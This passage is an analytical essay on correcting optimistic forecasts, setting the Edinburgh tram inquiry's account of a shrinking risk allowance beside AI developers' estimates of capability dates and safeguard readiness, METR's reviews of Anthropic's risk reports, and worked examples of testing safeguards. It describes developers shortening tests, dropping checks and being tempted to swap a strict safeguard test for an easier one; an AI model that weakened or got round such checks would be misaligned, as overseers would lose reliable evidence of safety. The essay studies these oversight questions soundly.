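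The six weeks, which end around 11 January 2027, are themselves an estimate of safety readiness. A longer delay would show that the estimate was optimistic. Unless Anthropic publishes its standard beforehand, a release on that date would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic could have either finished the work or accepted a lower standard.

### Direction and size

It is fairly clear that estimates of how long it takes to put AI into service have been too optimistic. The NHS programme and the car companies all took at least twice as long as planned to do what they had promised. A health service planning a similar programme should probably expect the first clinical use after 10 to 18 months, instead of five. That range is not suitable for a company adding a chatbot to its website.

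Judgements about whether the technology is good enough have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic, and the METR trials suggest that the error can shrink within a year. It is unclear in which direction estimates of safety readiness err. Anthropic mostly finished short, well-defined tasks close to their dates, but its more ambitious research goals changed or disappeared before anyone could score them. A record of finished goals will therefore make safety teams look more punctual than they are.

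The safety sample is also far too small to base an uplift on. The biases of Anthropic's six finished goals have a standard deviation of 134 percentage points. By the same calculation as for release dates, estimating their average to within 10 points would require about 690 goals, which would take Anthropic roughly 70 years at the rate it finished the first six.

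## When the estimator is also the beneficiary

Even a large and reliable record of past errors will not improve a decision if the people making the estimate can cancel out the correction. HM Treasury relies on an approver who has less to gain from the project than its promoter. An AI developer often has no such approver for its estimates.

### Four roles

Someone makes the base estimate, someone gains if the project goes ahead, someone decides how large the correction should be, and someone can refuse.

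| Role | UK public project | Edinburgh's tram, December 2007 | AI developer's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the estimate | Project team | The council's tram company | Developer's staff |
| Gains from approval | Promoter | Tram company and council | Developer and its investors |
| Sets the correction | Project team, subject to independent review | Tram company | Developer, if anyone |
| Can refuse | Department, or the Treasury for some projects | Council | Developer |

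Even in the UK, the estimator and the beneficiary are not fully separate. Departments approve most of their own business cases, and project teams propose their own mitigation factors. But a department has other uses for the money, and the Treasury can refuse a project without losing anything it wanted to build.

At an AI developer, the staff who estimate when safeguards will be ready work for the managers who decide whether to release the product, and the company earns the revenue from it. Outside organisations test some models, usually with the developer's permission.

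### Offsetting

Suppose an approver accepts any project with a corrected cost of at most £150 million. Without an uplift, a promoter determined to win approval reports £150 million. If the approver introduces a 50% uplift, the promoter reports £100 million, and the corrected figure is still £150 million. For any uplift, the promoter can report:

base estimate = approval limit ÷ (1 + uplift)

The approver's records then become misleading too. Suppose the promoter submits a series of similar projects that really cost £180 million each. The approver introduces the 50% uplift after the first project, and later raises it to match the latest overrun.

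| Project | Uplift | Base estimate | Corrected estimate | Final cost | Overrun against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | £150m | £150m | £180m | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | £100m | £150m | £180m | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | £83m | £150m | £180m | 116% |

The approver sees growing evidence that the uplift is too small, but promoters respond to each increase by lowering their base estimates. Honest promoters lose out. If a team honestly reports £110 million for a project that will cost £140 million, the uplift raises its figure to £165 million and the approver rejects the project, while the £180 million projects go ahead.

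The approver can stop this by paying someone else to price the same design. If an independent estimator puts the base cost at £120 million, the 50% uplift gives £180 million, which is over the limit.

The approver can check an estimate more cheaply by comparing unit costs. A base estimate of £100 million for a 10-kilometre tram line is £10 million per kilometre, and the approver can ask why other promoters' base estimates for similar lines were £12 million per kilometre. The approver can also follow one promoter over time. If its base estimates per kilometre fell by a third just after a 50% uplift came into force, with no change in design, that would be strong evidence that the promoter was offsetting the uplift.

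Penalties can make it unprofitable for a promoter to offset the correction by lowering its initial estimate. Suppose approval is worth £6 million to the promoter, which must pay a share of any cost above the corrected estimate. On an overrun of £30 million, a 10% share costs £3 million, which is too little to deter it, but a 25% share costs £7.5 million, more than approval is worth. The penalty works only if the promoter pays with its own money, and it may lead honest teams to pad their estimates.

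A published record of each promoter's estimates and final costs damages the reputation of promoters who repeatedly report estimates that are too low. If the approver used that record only to set the next uplift, the pattern in the table would continue, so the base estimate still needs an independent check.

### How Edinburgh chose its uplift

A promoter that sets its own uplift can reduce the total estimate by lowering the uplift and leaving the base estimate unchanged. The best-documented example is the Edinburgh tram, the subject of a public inquiry that reported in 2023.

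Arup's 2004 review, described earlier, covered an early business case for the Edinburgh tram. The City of Edinburgh Council owned the project and had to pay for any overrun. It lacked the expertise to manage the work, so it appointed tie Limited, a company it wholly owned. The budget for a line from the airport to Newhaven was £545 million, including a £500 million grant from the Scottish ministers. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations*, the tram was tie's only remaining project by late 2007, and losing the grant would almost certainly have ended the company.

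In 2005 tie prepared a draft business case in which the available funding was 54% more than the base estimate, so the choice of uplift determined whether the project looked affordable.

| Uplift | Cost per £100 of base estimate | Within the £154 available? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard civil engineering, 44% | £144 | Yes |
| Railways at P80, 57% | £157 | No |
| Non-standard civil engineering, 66% | £166 | No |

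The company, tie, chose 44%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, pointed out that this percentage came from a class of only three projects, all of them roads. The Department for Transport had published its railway figures in 2004, but tie did not use them.

In its draft, tie attributed the choice to class the tram as standard to advice from Mott MacDonald's study team. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* records another reason from tie's risk manager, Bourke, who told the inquiry that classing the tram as non-standard would have led to an allowance that could frighten funders and "compromise the deliverability of the system". This is unusually direct evidence of motive, because an estimator objected to a figure because of its effect on the project's chances.

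The company, tie, then reduced the uplift from 44% to 24%. Each person responsible for a risk scored how far they had dealt with it, and tie averaged the scores. It credited itself with progress on all 237 risks it had identified, although nobody could know before construction whether the measures would work. Arup had already called the case for such reductions weak and warned that averaging the scores had probably made the uplift too low.

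In the same draft, tie claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within the available funding, although the railway data implied at least a 20% chance of exceeding it.

### From 24% to nothing

By the final business case of December 2007, tie had dropped the uplift. The estimate was £498 million, including a £49 million risk allowance. This allowance came from a Monte Carlo simulation based on the team's own judgement of each risk. The company argued that setting it at P90 was more cautious than following the official guidance, which at that stage required the average value of the identified risks plus a 6% uplift.

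Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this claim with tie's figures for the line and a planned branch. They inferred a base estimate of £528.4 million, and the average value of the risks was £38.6 million:

recommended allowance = £38.6m + 6% × (£528.4m + £38.6m) = £72.6m

The P90 allowance was £51.6 million, so the supposedly more cautious method provided £21 million less. Even the recommended figure was probably too low. The P90 overrun was 68% in the department's railway data, but 15% of construction costs in tie's simulation.

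The business case also said that tie had dropped the uplift in consultation with Transport Scotland, the national transport agency. The inquiry found no record of approval, accepted an official's evidence that the agency had not endorsed the decision, and concluded that the business case was misleading.

In February 2008 tie recorded a net increase of £18.65 million in its other costs and cut the risk allowance to £30.3 million, which left the total at exactly £498 million. This was offsetting in reverse, because the correction fell to make room for a higher base. Hamill, who had succeeded Bourke as risk manager, objected in an email that tie was reducing the allowance while still carrying the risks.

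The company also moved from P90 to P80, which lowered the allowance from £31 million to £28 million, without pointing this out to the council. In May, just after signing the contracts, Hamill's superiors told him to cut the allowance for delay by another £1.3 million. He typed fixed numbers over the spreadsheet's formulas and told colleagues that he had "pockled" it, a Scots word that implies minor dishonesty. He said this would help get the result past the council, "as I doubt they will notice what I have done".

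### The missing checks

The council could have refused, but its senior officials treated the council and tie as "one family" and discouraged their own staff from challenging the company. When those staff wanted the consultancy Turner & Townsend to review the risks in 2007, tie objected and persuaded the council to rely on a government review team instead. The inquiry found that the consultants would have examined the risks in more detail.

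Transport Scotland had also been able to stop the project. The Scottish National Party had promised to cancel the tram, but after it formed a government in May 2007, parliament voted to continue the project. Ministers kept paying the grant but gave up the agency's veto over governance and its power to withhold approval at certain points. The agency therefore did not examine the final business case. In its response to the inquiry, the Scottish Government stressed that nine of the ten headline causes of failure concerned the council and tie. The tenth concerned ministers, who had removed the most independent approver, Transport Scotland.

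Some outsiders did review the project. In June 2007 Audit Scotland, the public spending auditor, reported that its management arrangements "appear sound". But someone at tie had kept two slides that showed design delays out of the auditors' briefing. The government reviewers called tie's risk monitoring "impressive". Both reviews were short, and according to the inquiry they gave the council and parliament false reassurance.

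### What the correction could have done

The tram opened in May 2014, almost three years late, on a shorter line that ended at York Place. The inquiry's best estimate of the cost is £835.7 million, 53% more than the budget for the full line. Adding the estimate for the extension to Newhaven brings the total to £1,043 million, 91% more than that budget.

The inquiry blamed this overrun mainly on the construction contract, which tie signed before the design was finished or the underground pipes and cables were out of the way. The contract left the council paying for much of what changed afterwards. The missing uplift did not cause the overrun.

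Adding a proper uplift of 57% to the base estimate of £449 million gives £705 million, which would not have covered the cost either. But that is £160 million above the budget, so councillors would have had a clear reason to shorten the line, renegotiate the contract or cancel the project before signing.

Dishonesty alone does not explain the case either. The official guidance invited teams to reduce their uplifts, and Bourke told the inquiry that tie had believed its risk management was good enough to make an uplift unnecessary. That belief and the wish to keep the estimate within the budget were both reasons to leave out the uplift, and nobody independent of tie had the information and the authority to question them.

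### Outside estimates in Norway and the United States

Norway has gone further than the UK in separating the estimator from the beneficiary. Since 2000, its finance ministry has hired outside consultants to examine the cost estimates for the largest state projects before parliament sets a budget, normally at about P85, the amount estimated to have an 85% chance of being enough. Knut Samset and Gro Holst Volden, who study the scheme at a Norwegian university, reviewed the first 40 finished projects in 2013 and found that about 80% had stayed within their budgets, which is consistent with the intended 85% given the small sample.

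However, no comparable group of large projects went without the check. The consultants also arrived late in planning, and in the 12 Norwegian projects described earlier, most of the cost growth came before construction. In 2005 Norway added an earlier review, at the point where the government chooses between solutions.

In the United States, the defence department has long had its own cost analysts prepare a second estimate for major programmes, but officials have not always used it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2006 on a weather satellite programme run jointly with civilian agencies. In 2003 decision-makers had relied on the programme office's estimate of $7.2 billion instead of an independent estimate of $8.8 billion. By 2006 the expected cost was more than $11 billion, for four satellites instead of six. The independent estimate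 was much closer, but the expected cost was still at least 25% above it.

Congress strengthened the requirement for independent estimates in 2009, but better rules may have only a limited effect while programmes compete for money. David McNicol and Linda Wu of the Institute for Defense Analyses found in 2014 that weapons programmes approved when budgets were tight later overran by much more than those approved when money was plentiful. They found less evidence that changes in the approval rules had made a difference. This fits the incentive to underestimate, which is strongest when many programmes are competing for the same money.

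NASA relies more on choosing a cautious percentile. Since 2009 it has generally budgeted its large projects to have a 70% chance of meeting both their cost and their schedule. Project teams prepare the analysis, and although a review board examines it, an overconfident team can still produce a "70%" figure that is too low. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported average cost growth of 27.6% across NASA's major projects in development, and average launch delays of about 13 months.

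Those averages do not show that the rule failed. If seven projects in ten finished on budget and the other three doubled in cost, the average growth would be 30%, even though the 70% was exactly right. The total also included the James Webb Space Telescope, a very expensive project that NASA approved before the rule existed. To test the rule, NASA would need to count how many of the projects under the rule stayed within both limits.

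### Which answer pays an AI developer

A project's promoter nearly always gains from a low cost estimate, but an AI developer can gain from either an early or a late capability date. An early date may attract investors and recruits, while a late one may persuade legislators that new rules can wait, so the same company could prefer an early date when raising money and a late one when testifying to a parliament. But a company that expects regulation to hurt its rivals more than itself may instead want legislators to believe that powerful systems are close.

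A uniform uplift cannot correct for an incentive that sometimes favours shorter estimates and sometimes longer ones. It would be more useful to record and compare the dates a developer gives each audience, or to compare its public forecasts with the ones it uses to buy computing power and plan staffing.

The incentive is clearer for safety readiness, because the company usually earns more if the answer is "ready". If a new model would bring in $50 million a week, a team that asks for six more weeks of tests is asking the company to postpone $300 million of revenue. This incentive would produce shortened tests like those described earlier, although the developer gave other explanations. The company also has reasons to be cautious, including lawsuits, damage to its reputation and the staff's own fear of causing harm. Anthropic's decision to pause releases in November shows that these can outweigh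 the revenue.

A correction to a readiness estimate is also easier to offset than a correction to a cost estimate. A team can lower its estimate of the testing time, but it can also drop the hardest tests, keep the planned date and truthfully report that it finished on time. An outside assessor therefore has to check the standard for readiness as well as the schedule.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

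Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a developer's private and published estimates. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

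The public statement therefore matched the private central estimate but left out the uncertainty around it. The evidence against tie is stronger, since tie changed the figures themselves. The omission still mattered, because a reader could take "not yet" to mean that the company was well below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

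METR made its own estimate at the same time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Different ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outside estimators may have less reason to skew a figure, but METR's estimate was still very uncertain.

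These figures differ slightly from the factor in the risk report because they include faster progress from any cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled and AI supplied that share of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, so Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" may have been literally true.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, especially for anyone worried about the speed of AI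 development, but the redactions prevent other researchers from checking the result. A second evaluator with the same access could check it without publishing the evidence.

An earlier assessment had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a developer that can choose its reviewer, limit the evidence and stop publication has more control over its reviewers than tie had over the government reviewers in Edinburgh. Anthropic has since given METR much more access, but it did so by choice.

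### Telling investors

On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration, so Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without conceding that its August figures were wrong. The timing suggests that METR's work may have contributed, but does not prove it.

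A securities filing carries penalties that a voluntary risk report may not. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the document a company files to sell shares to the public contains a false or misleading statement that would matter to them. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. A law that protects many company forecasts from lawsuits does not cover initial public offerings.

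In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. A developer that told investors its safeguards were adequate, without mentioning that its own testers disagreed, could therefore be liable.

The law also gives companies a reason to list every risk they can think of, since leaving out a warning can be much riskier in court than including an unnecessary one. Anthropic's statement about its threshold may partly reflect this caution. The statement may also have appealed to investors, because a company whose AI is accelerating its own research sounds like a good investment.

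Securities law compensates investors who lose money, but it does little for members of the public harmed by an unsafe model while the share price stays high. The Edinburgh inquiry came closer to a public remedy when it asked ministers to consider making companies and individuals pay damages for knowingly misleading a council, and to consider a new criminal offence. Edinburgh's council had no effective remedy against tie because it owned and funded the company.

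### Giving someone else the power to refuse

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed laws that would take some of the four roles away from developers, including Anthropic. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

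Outside testers could correct a developer's judgement that it was ready, and the government could act on the correction. Evaluators inside the company would be harder to mislead than the auditors in Edinburgh, who depended on tie's briefing. The waiting period, by contrast, does not depend on anyone's estimate, so a team cannot shorten a fixed 60 days by reporting that it will need only 40.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules meant to protect the public end up serving the companies they regulate. Large developers can afford compliance more easily. A $10 million assessment would take 10% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $100 million, but only 0.1% for one that earns $10 billion. An established developer could also push for the law to require the safety methods it already uses.

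Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine the proposal as sceptically as any promoter's estimate, but it does not show that the proposal is wrong. Concern about self-interest would be greater if established developers wrote the standards, chose their own assessors or could use the rules to keep smaller companies out. It would be smaller if the rules covered only the most capable models and a public body appointed the assessors, as the finance ministry does in Norway. The government would also need enough expertise to use its power, and the willingness to call on that expertise. Scottish ministers had experts who could have examined the tram contract but decided not to use them.

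### Why insiders should still make the estimate

These problems don't mean that outsiders should make the base estimate, since developers know about models they have not released and tests that failed. Expert forecasters have underestimated AI progress partly because Anthropic already had a model whose scores they had not seen. METR also relied on interviews and internal data. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, Mowshowitz was grateful for how much new and sometimes alarming information Anthropic had volunteered. A hostile review system could discourage that openness.

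Insiders' judgments need checking even when they have the best information, as they did for Anthropic's February risk report. The evidence behind the report included a survey, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites research showing that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic also asked too narrow a question. METR thought that it had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

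A sensible division would leave the base estimate to the people doing the work, and let people who do not gain from approval correct it and refuse the project. The insiders also need a way to warn those approvers directly. In Edinburgh, tie's own risk manager, Hamill, gave the clearest early warning about the shrinking risk allowance three months before the company signed the contract, but he sent it only to his superior and one colleague, both at tie. A rule that such warnings also go to the approver would have put it in front of the council, although officials who discouraged questions from their own staff might have ignored it.

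## A trial correction of an AI developer's estimates

A hypothetical case shows what could happen if an AI developer adopted the Treasury's method. The developer expects that in 12 months it will have a model that could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. It expects to have adequate safeguards against this in 10 months, which leaves a margin of two months.

### The same uplift on both estimates

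Applying HM Treasury's 54% duration uplift for equipment and development to both estimates gives:

capability: 12 × 1.54 = 18.5 months

safeguards: 10 × 1.54 = 15.4 months

The margin grows from 2 months to 3.1, so the plan looks safer, although the only change is that the developer now expects everything to take longer. The same thing happens with any shared uplift, because:

corrected margin = (1 + uplift) × original margin

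A shared uplift can make a margin larger but can never show that the margin doesn't exist.

If the developer applies the 54% to the safeguards alone, the safeguards arrive after 15.4 months and the capability still arrives after 12. For 3.4 months, the developer has a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Using the schedule overruns of British software projects in the Department for Transport's 2020 data gives similar or worse results.

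| Correction to the safeguards | Ready after (months) | Compared with the capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 2 months early |
| British software, median (51%) | 15.1 | 3.1 months late |
| HM Treasury (54%) | 15.4 | 3.4 months late |
| British software, mean (78%) | 17.8 | 5.8 months late |
| British software, 80th percentile (140%) | 24.0 | 12 months late |

The plan is fragile whichever of these is right. The margin disappears if the safeguards overrun by 20% (12 ÷ 10 − 1), and the typical British software project overran by more than twice that.

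### Which way to correct each estimate

Adding time to the safeguards estimate is cautious because the danger is that the safeguards will be late. The danger with the capability is that it will come early, so moving its expected date from 12 months to 18.5 is not cautious. It makes the safeguards team appear to have 6.5 more months, which it may not have.

The cautious direction also depends on who is using the forecast. The developer's finance department may be counting on revenue from the new model, so it should plan for the capability to arrive late. The developer should record the forecast as a range and let each department choose the date that suits its decision.

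Correcting a bias is different from being cautious. Past errors show which way to adjust an estimate, but which way to be cautious depends on the consequences of being wrong. If the developer's leaders have always expected capabilities sooner than they arrived, the most accurate correction would lengthen their 12-month estimate, but the safety team should still prepare for the possibility that they are right this time. Capability forecasts have been both too early and too late, so it seems best to leave the 12-month estimate unchanged unless the forecaster has a long record, and to plan for an early date within the range in either case.

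An example shows why the range matters. Suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive after 6, 12 or 24 months, and the safeguards after 10, 15 or 20, independently of each other. The safeguards come first in only four of the nine combinations. In the other five, the capability comes first, by an average of 7.6 months. The average arrival time is 14 months for the capability and 15 for the safeguards, so comparing only the averages would show a one-month gap and hide most of the danger.

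The choice of percentile should depend on how costly each kind of error is. If the cost rises steadily with each month of error, the best percentile to plan on is:

cost of a month late ÷ (cost of a month late + cost of a month early)

*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* suggests the 80th percentile as a rule of thumb for the upper end of the allowance. By this formula, the 80th percentile is right if finishing a month late is four times as bad as finishing a month early. A developer might think that a month without safeguards is 19 times as bad as finishing a month early, and would then plan on the 95th percentile. With 36 British projects, however, the 95th percentile depends almost entirely on the worst two or three.

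### Choosing a reference class

The developer could also have used other past projects. According to *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021), there is a basic conflict between making a class large and keeping its members similar to the case at hand. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) warns that a class of very similar cases can be so small that its forecast is biased too. Both papers deal with company sales, where listed companies publish new results every year, while safety projects have no comparable supply of data.

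The table shows what several classes would imply for the 10-month estimate. Anthropic's safety goals stand in for the invented developer's own record.

| Reference class | Finished projects | Ready at the median overrun (months) | Ready at the mean overrun (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| British software | 36 | 15.1 | 17.8 |
| International software | 1,318 | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| Anthropic's safety goals | 6 | 10.1 | 14.9 |
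| xAI's updated safety policy | 1 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

At the median, the safeguards are three months late if the correction uses the British software class, and on time if it uses international software or Anthropic's goals. At the mean, they are late in every row because each of the larger classes contains some very long delays.

The software classes have the most data, but their projects ended by 2017, and probably few involved unsolved research problems. The developer's own record is more relevant because it reflects the same managers and working habits, but most of Anthropic's six finished goals were much shorter than the invented plan. The closest match is the search for weaknesses in its own safeguards, which Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) described at the outset as a research problem whose progress "may be hard to predict". Anthropic gave it a little over 10 months and finished 28%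 early. A correction based on this goal alone would have the invented safeguards ready after about seven months, which is the most optimistic estimate but rests on a single case.

Other laboratories' safety projects would be the most natural reference class, but few laboratories have published both a target date and a result. xAI's policy was a document, which is much easier to finish than a working safeguard. OpenAI closed its four-year programme on superintelligence after ten months, so it has no completion date. Leaving out projects that closed early could make the forecast far too optimistic. Suppose a developer finds ten past safety projects, of which six finished, with overruns of 0%, 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 120%, and four closed early.

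The median overrun of the six finished projects is 20%, so the safeguards would be ready at 12 months, just in time. If the developer instead ranks the four abandoned projects as later than any finished one, the median of all ten lies between 60% and 120%. At the midpoint, 90%, the safeguards would be ready at 19 months. The 80th percentile has no date because more than 20% of the projects never finished. An average could not include the abandoned projects in this way.

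Statistical tests can help decide whether to combine two classes. Oxford Global Projects, which produced the 2020 transport study, compared 94 bridges with 75 tunnels, found no significant difference in their cost overruns (p = 0.40), and kept them together. Its comparison of British and foreign roads gave mixed results. One test, mainly sensitive to differences in the typical overrun, found no significant difference (p = 0.08), while two tests of the whole distribution found a clear one (p ≤ 0.001). Two classes can therefore have similar typical overruns but different extremes, and the extremes matter most for a safeguard. With only six goals, these tests would probably miss even a large difference.

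Instead of choosing one class, the developer could start with the large one and give its own record more weight as it grows:

weight on own record = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of projects the developer has finished, and k is the number at which its own record should get as much weight as the outside class. If k is 20, six finished goals get a weight of 23%. Combining Anthropic's mean of 49% with the British software mean of 78% then gives an uplift of about 71%, so the safeguards would be ready after 17 months. Choosing k takes judgement, and the developer should choose it before seeing the resulting estimate.

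### Reference classes for the capability

Finding a reference class for the capability forecast is much harder. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI would match human abilities by 2036 without relying on detailed views about AI. He treated each year of research since 1956 as another attempt, and looked at how often people had achieved comparable ambitions in science and technology. His central estimate was 8%, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from about 1% to 18%.

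Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, objected the same year to how loosely people used the term "outside view". They applied it to extrapolated trends, expert opinion and rough analogies, although the evidence for reference class forecasting does not show that these other methods work. The objection is fair. An extrapolated trend may well forecast better than a poor reference class, but it needs its own record of accuracy.

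Those other methods disagree by about a decade. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews estimates of when AI will reach broadly human-level performance. In early 2026, prediction markets and projections based on computing power gave central dates in the 2030s, while the latest large expert survey gave 2047. The definitions differ somewhat, which could explain part of the disagreement. None of these sources provides a set of finished cases from which to calculate an uplift for the developer's 12-month estimate.

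### When research speeds up

An uplift also assumes that future projects will resemble past ones, but AI may be changing how long research takes. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's November estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Suppose the invented developer based its 12-month estimate on the old pace and now progresses 1.9 times as fast. The capability would arrive after 12 ÷ 1.9, or 6.3 months. The ends of the interval give 8 months and 4.3 months. If the safeguards still take 10 months, the capability would arrive before they are ready at any speed-up above 1.2 times.

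Forecasters had not expected such a large speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. At 1.15, the developer's safeguards would still have been ready in time, but at 1.3 they would have been almost a month late. Mowshowitz adds that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. A developer that checked its forecast against new evidence every month would have noticed the problem earlier than one that did so once a year.

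The speed-up could help the safeguards too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why researchers' own work may have accelerated by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. AI capability grows through more computing power for training and through better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in computing power, algorithms have to contribute three units, three times as much as before. If computing power had contributed only half as much as algorithms, the factor would be 2.5.

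2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments does not change, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

3. Discoveries become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough estimate is a factor of 10, which is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report.

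Cotra considers the result very uncertain, and the second step depends heavily on the assumed balance between researchers and experiments. But if the result is roughly right, safety work that needs many hours of skilled labour and little computing power could speed up more than capabilities progress has.

Probably not all safety work will. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's search for weaknesses, which automation made much faster, had clear answers too, because an attack either gets past a safeguard or it doesn't. An argument that a model is trustworthy is much harder to judge, so people still have to check it. Anthropic warned in its goals for 2026 that applying interpretability methods to new models might take longer than the time available before their release.

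Physical security can take even longer. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within the one to two years in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It also warned that automated research could make AI progress too fast for safety measures to keep up.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which might have provided some evidence on whether safety work was keeping pace. Anthropic dropped this check partway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion. Even a completed check would have measured only the resources that went into safety work, not how quickly the work advanced.

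The developer should therefore estimate each part of its safeguards separately. Suppose half of the 10 months is for research that AI makes four times as fast, and the other half is for hiring, outside review and physical security, which AI does not affect:

5 ÷ 4 + 5 = 6.25 months

The safeguards would then arrive at almost the same time as the faster capability. But the second half still resembles an ordinary project, so the developer should also apply the 54% uplift to it:

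5 ÷ 4 + 5 × 1.54 = 8.95 months

The safeguards are now 2.6 months late. Even if AI did the research instantly, the other half of the work would take 7.7 months, so the safeguards would still be late. Hiring more researchers would do little to solve this, but starting the outside review earlier would help.

To keep its own record current, the developer could give recent projects more weight, although this makes the record less informative. If it finishes one project a month and halves the weight of each project every six months, even a very long record contains only as much information as about 17 equally weighted projects. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 the minimum. Halving the weight once a year raises the figure to about 35, but the uplift then adjusts more slowly.

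### How far a safeguard could fall short

So far in this example, we have assumed that the safeguards will be adequate once finished. To decide what counts as adequate, the developer could use a switching value, which here is the failure rate at which release would stop being worthwhile.

Suppose releasing the model would bring £400 million of benefits a year, 1,000 people a year would try to use it for a serious attack, and each successful attack would cause £20 million of damage. If the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, as the developer expects, ten attacks a year would succeed and cause £200 million of damage. If the safeguards stop only 98%, 20 attacks would succeed and cause £400 million of damage, and the release would no longer be worthwhile.

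An ordinary uplift would be a poor way to correct this estimate because the result depends on which figure is adjusted. On average, British software projects delivered 29% less benefit than expected. Lowering the 99% by 29% gives about 70%, or almost 300 successful attacks, while raising the 1% failure rate by 29% gives 13. Only the second result would allow the release. The switching value avoids this problem because it doesn't require the developer to predict the size of the error.

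The developer can then design a test around the switching value. Suppose the test consists of 1,000 independent attempts and allows up to 12 failures. If the true failure rate is 2%, the safeguards would wrongly pass only about 4% of the time. If the rate is 1%, as expected, they would pass about 79% of the time. Requiring 149 attempts without a single failure would give similar protection against a 2% failure rate, but safeguards with the expected 1% rate would pass only about 22% of the time. A team that kept failing such a test might reasonably conclude that it was too strict and be tempted to replace it with an easier one.

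Testing cannot settle whether to release the model if one successful attack could be catastrophic. If each successful attack did £10 billion of damage, the release would break even at one success in 25,000 attempts. Showing that the success rate was lower than that would take about 75,000 attempts without a success. The developer would need a different kind of protection, such as giving the model only to a few users it had checked.

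HM Treasury tells appraisers to consider what will happen to the benefits if operating costs are limited. This matters for safeguards that depend on people. Suppose the system produces 100 alerts a day and each reviewer can check 25. Four reviewers can check all of them, but if the developer employs only three, a quarter of the alerts will go unread. The safeguards could pass every test before release and still become inadequate after a budget cut.

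Competition can make a weak safeguard easier to justify. Suppose half of the attackers would switch to a rival's equally capable model if the developer delayed its own. Then the release adds only half as much damage, and the developer can tolerate a failure rate of 4% instead of 2%. But if every developer reasons this way, each can justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the others. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of Anthropic's safety policy, describes the company's related argument that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause. A public approver could avoid this problem by applying the same standard to every developer.

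### What the developer would need to record

A pilot would be impossible to score without good records. For every forecast, the developer would need:

- the date of the forecast, the exact claim, and the test for deciding whether it came true
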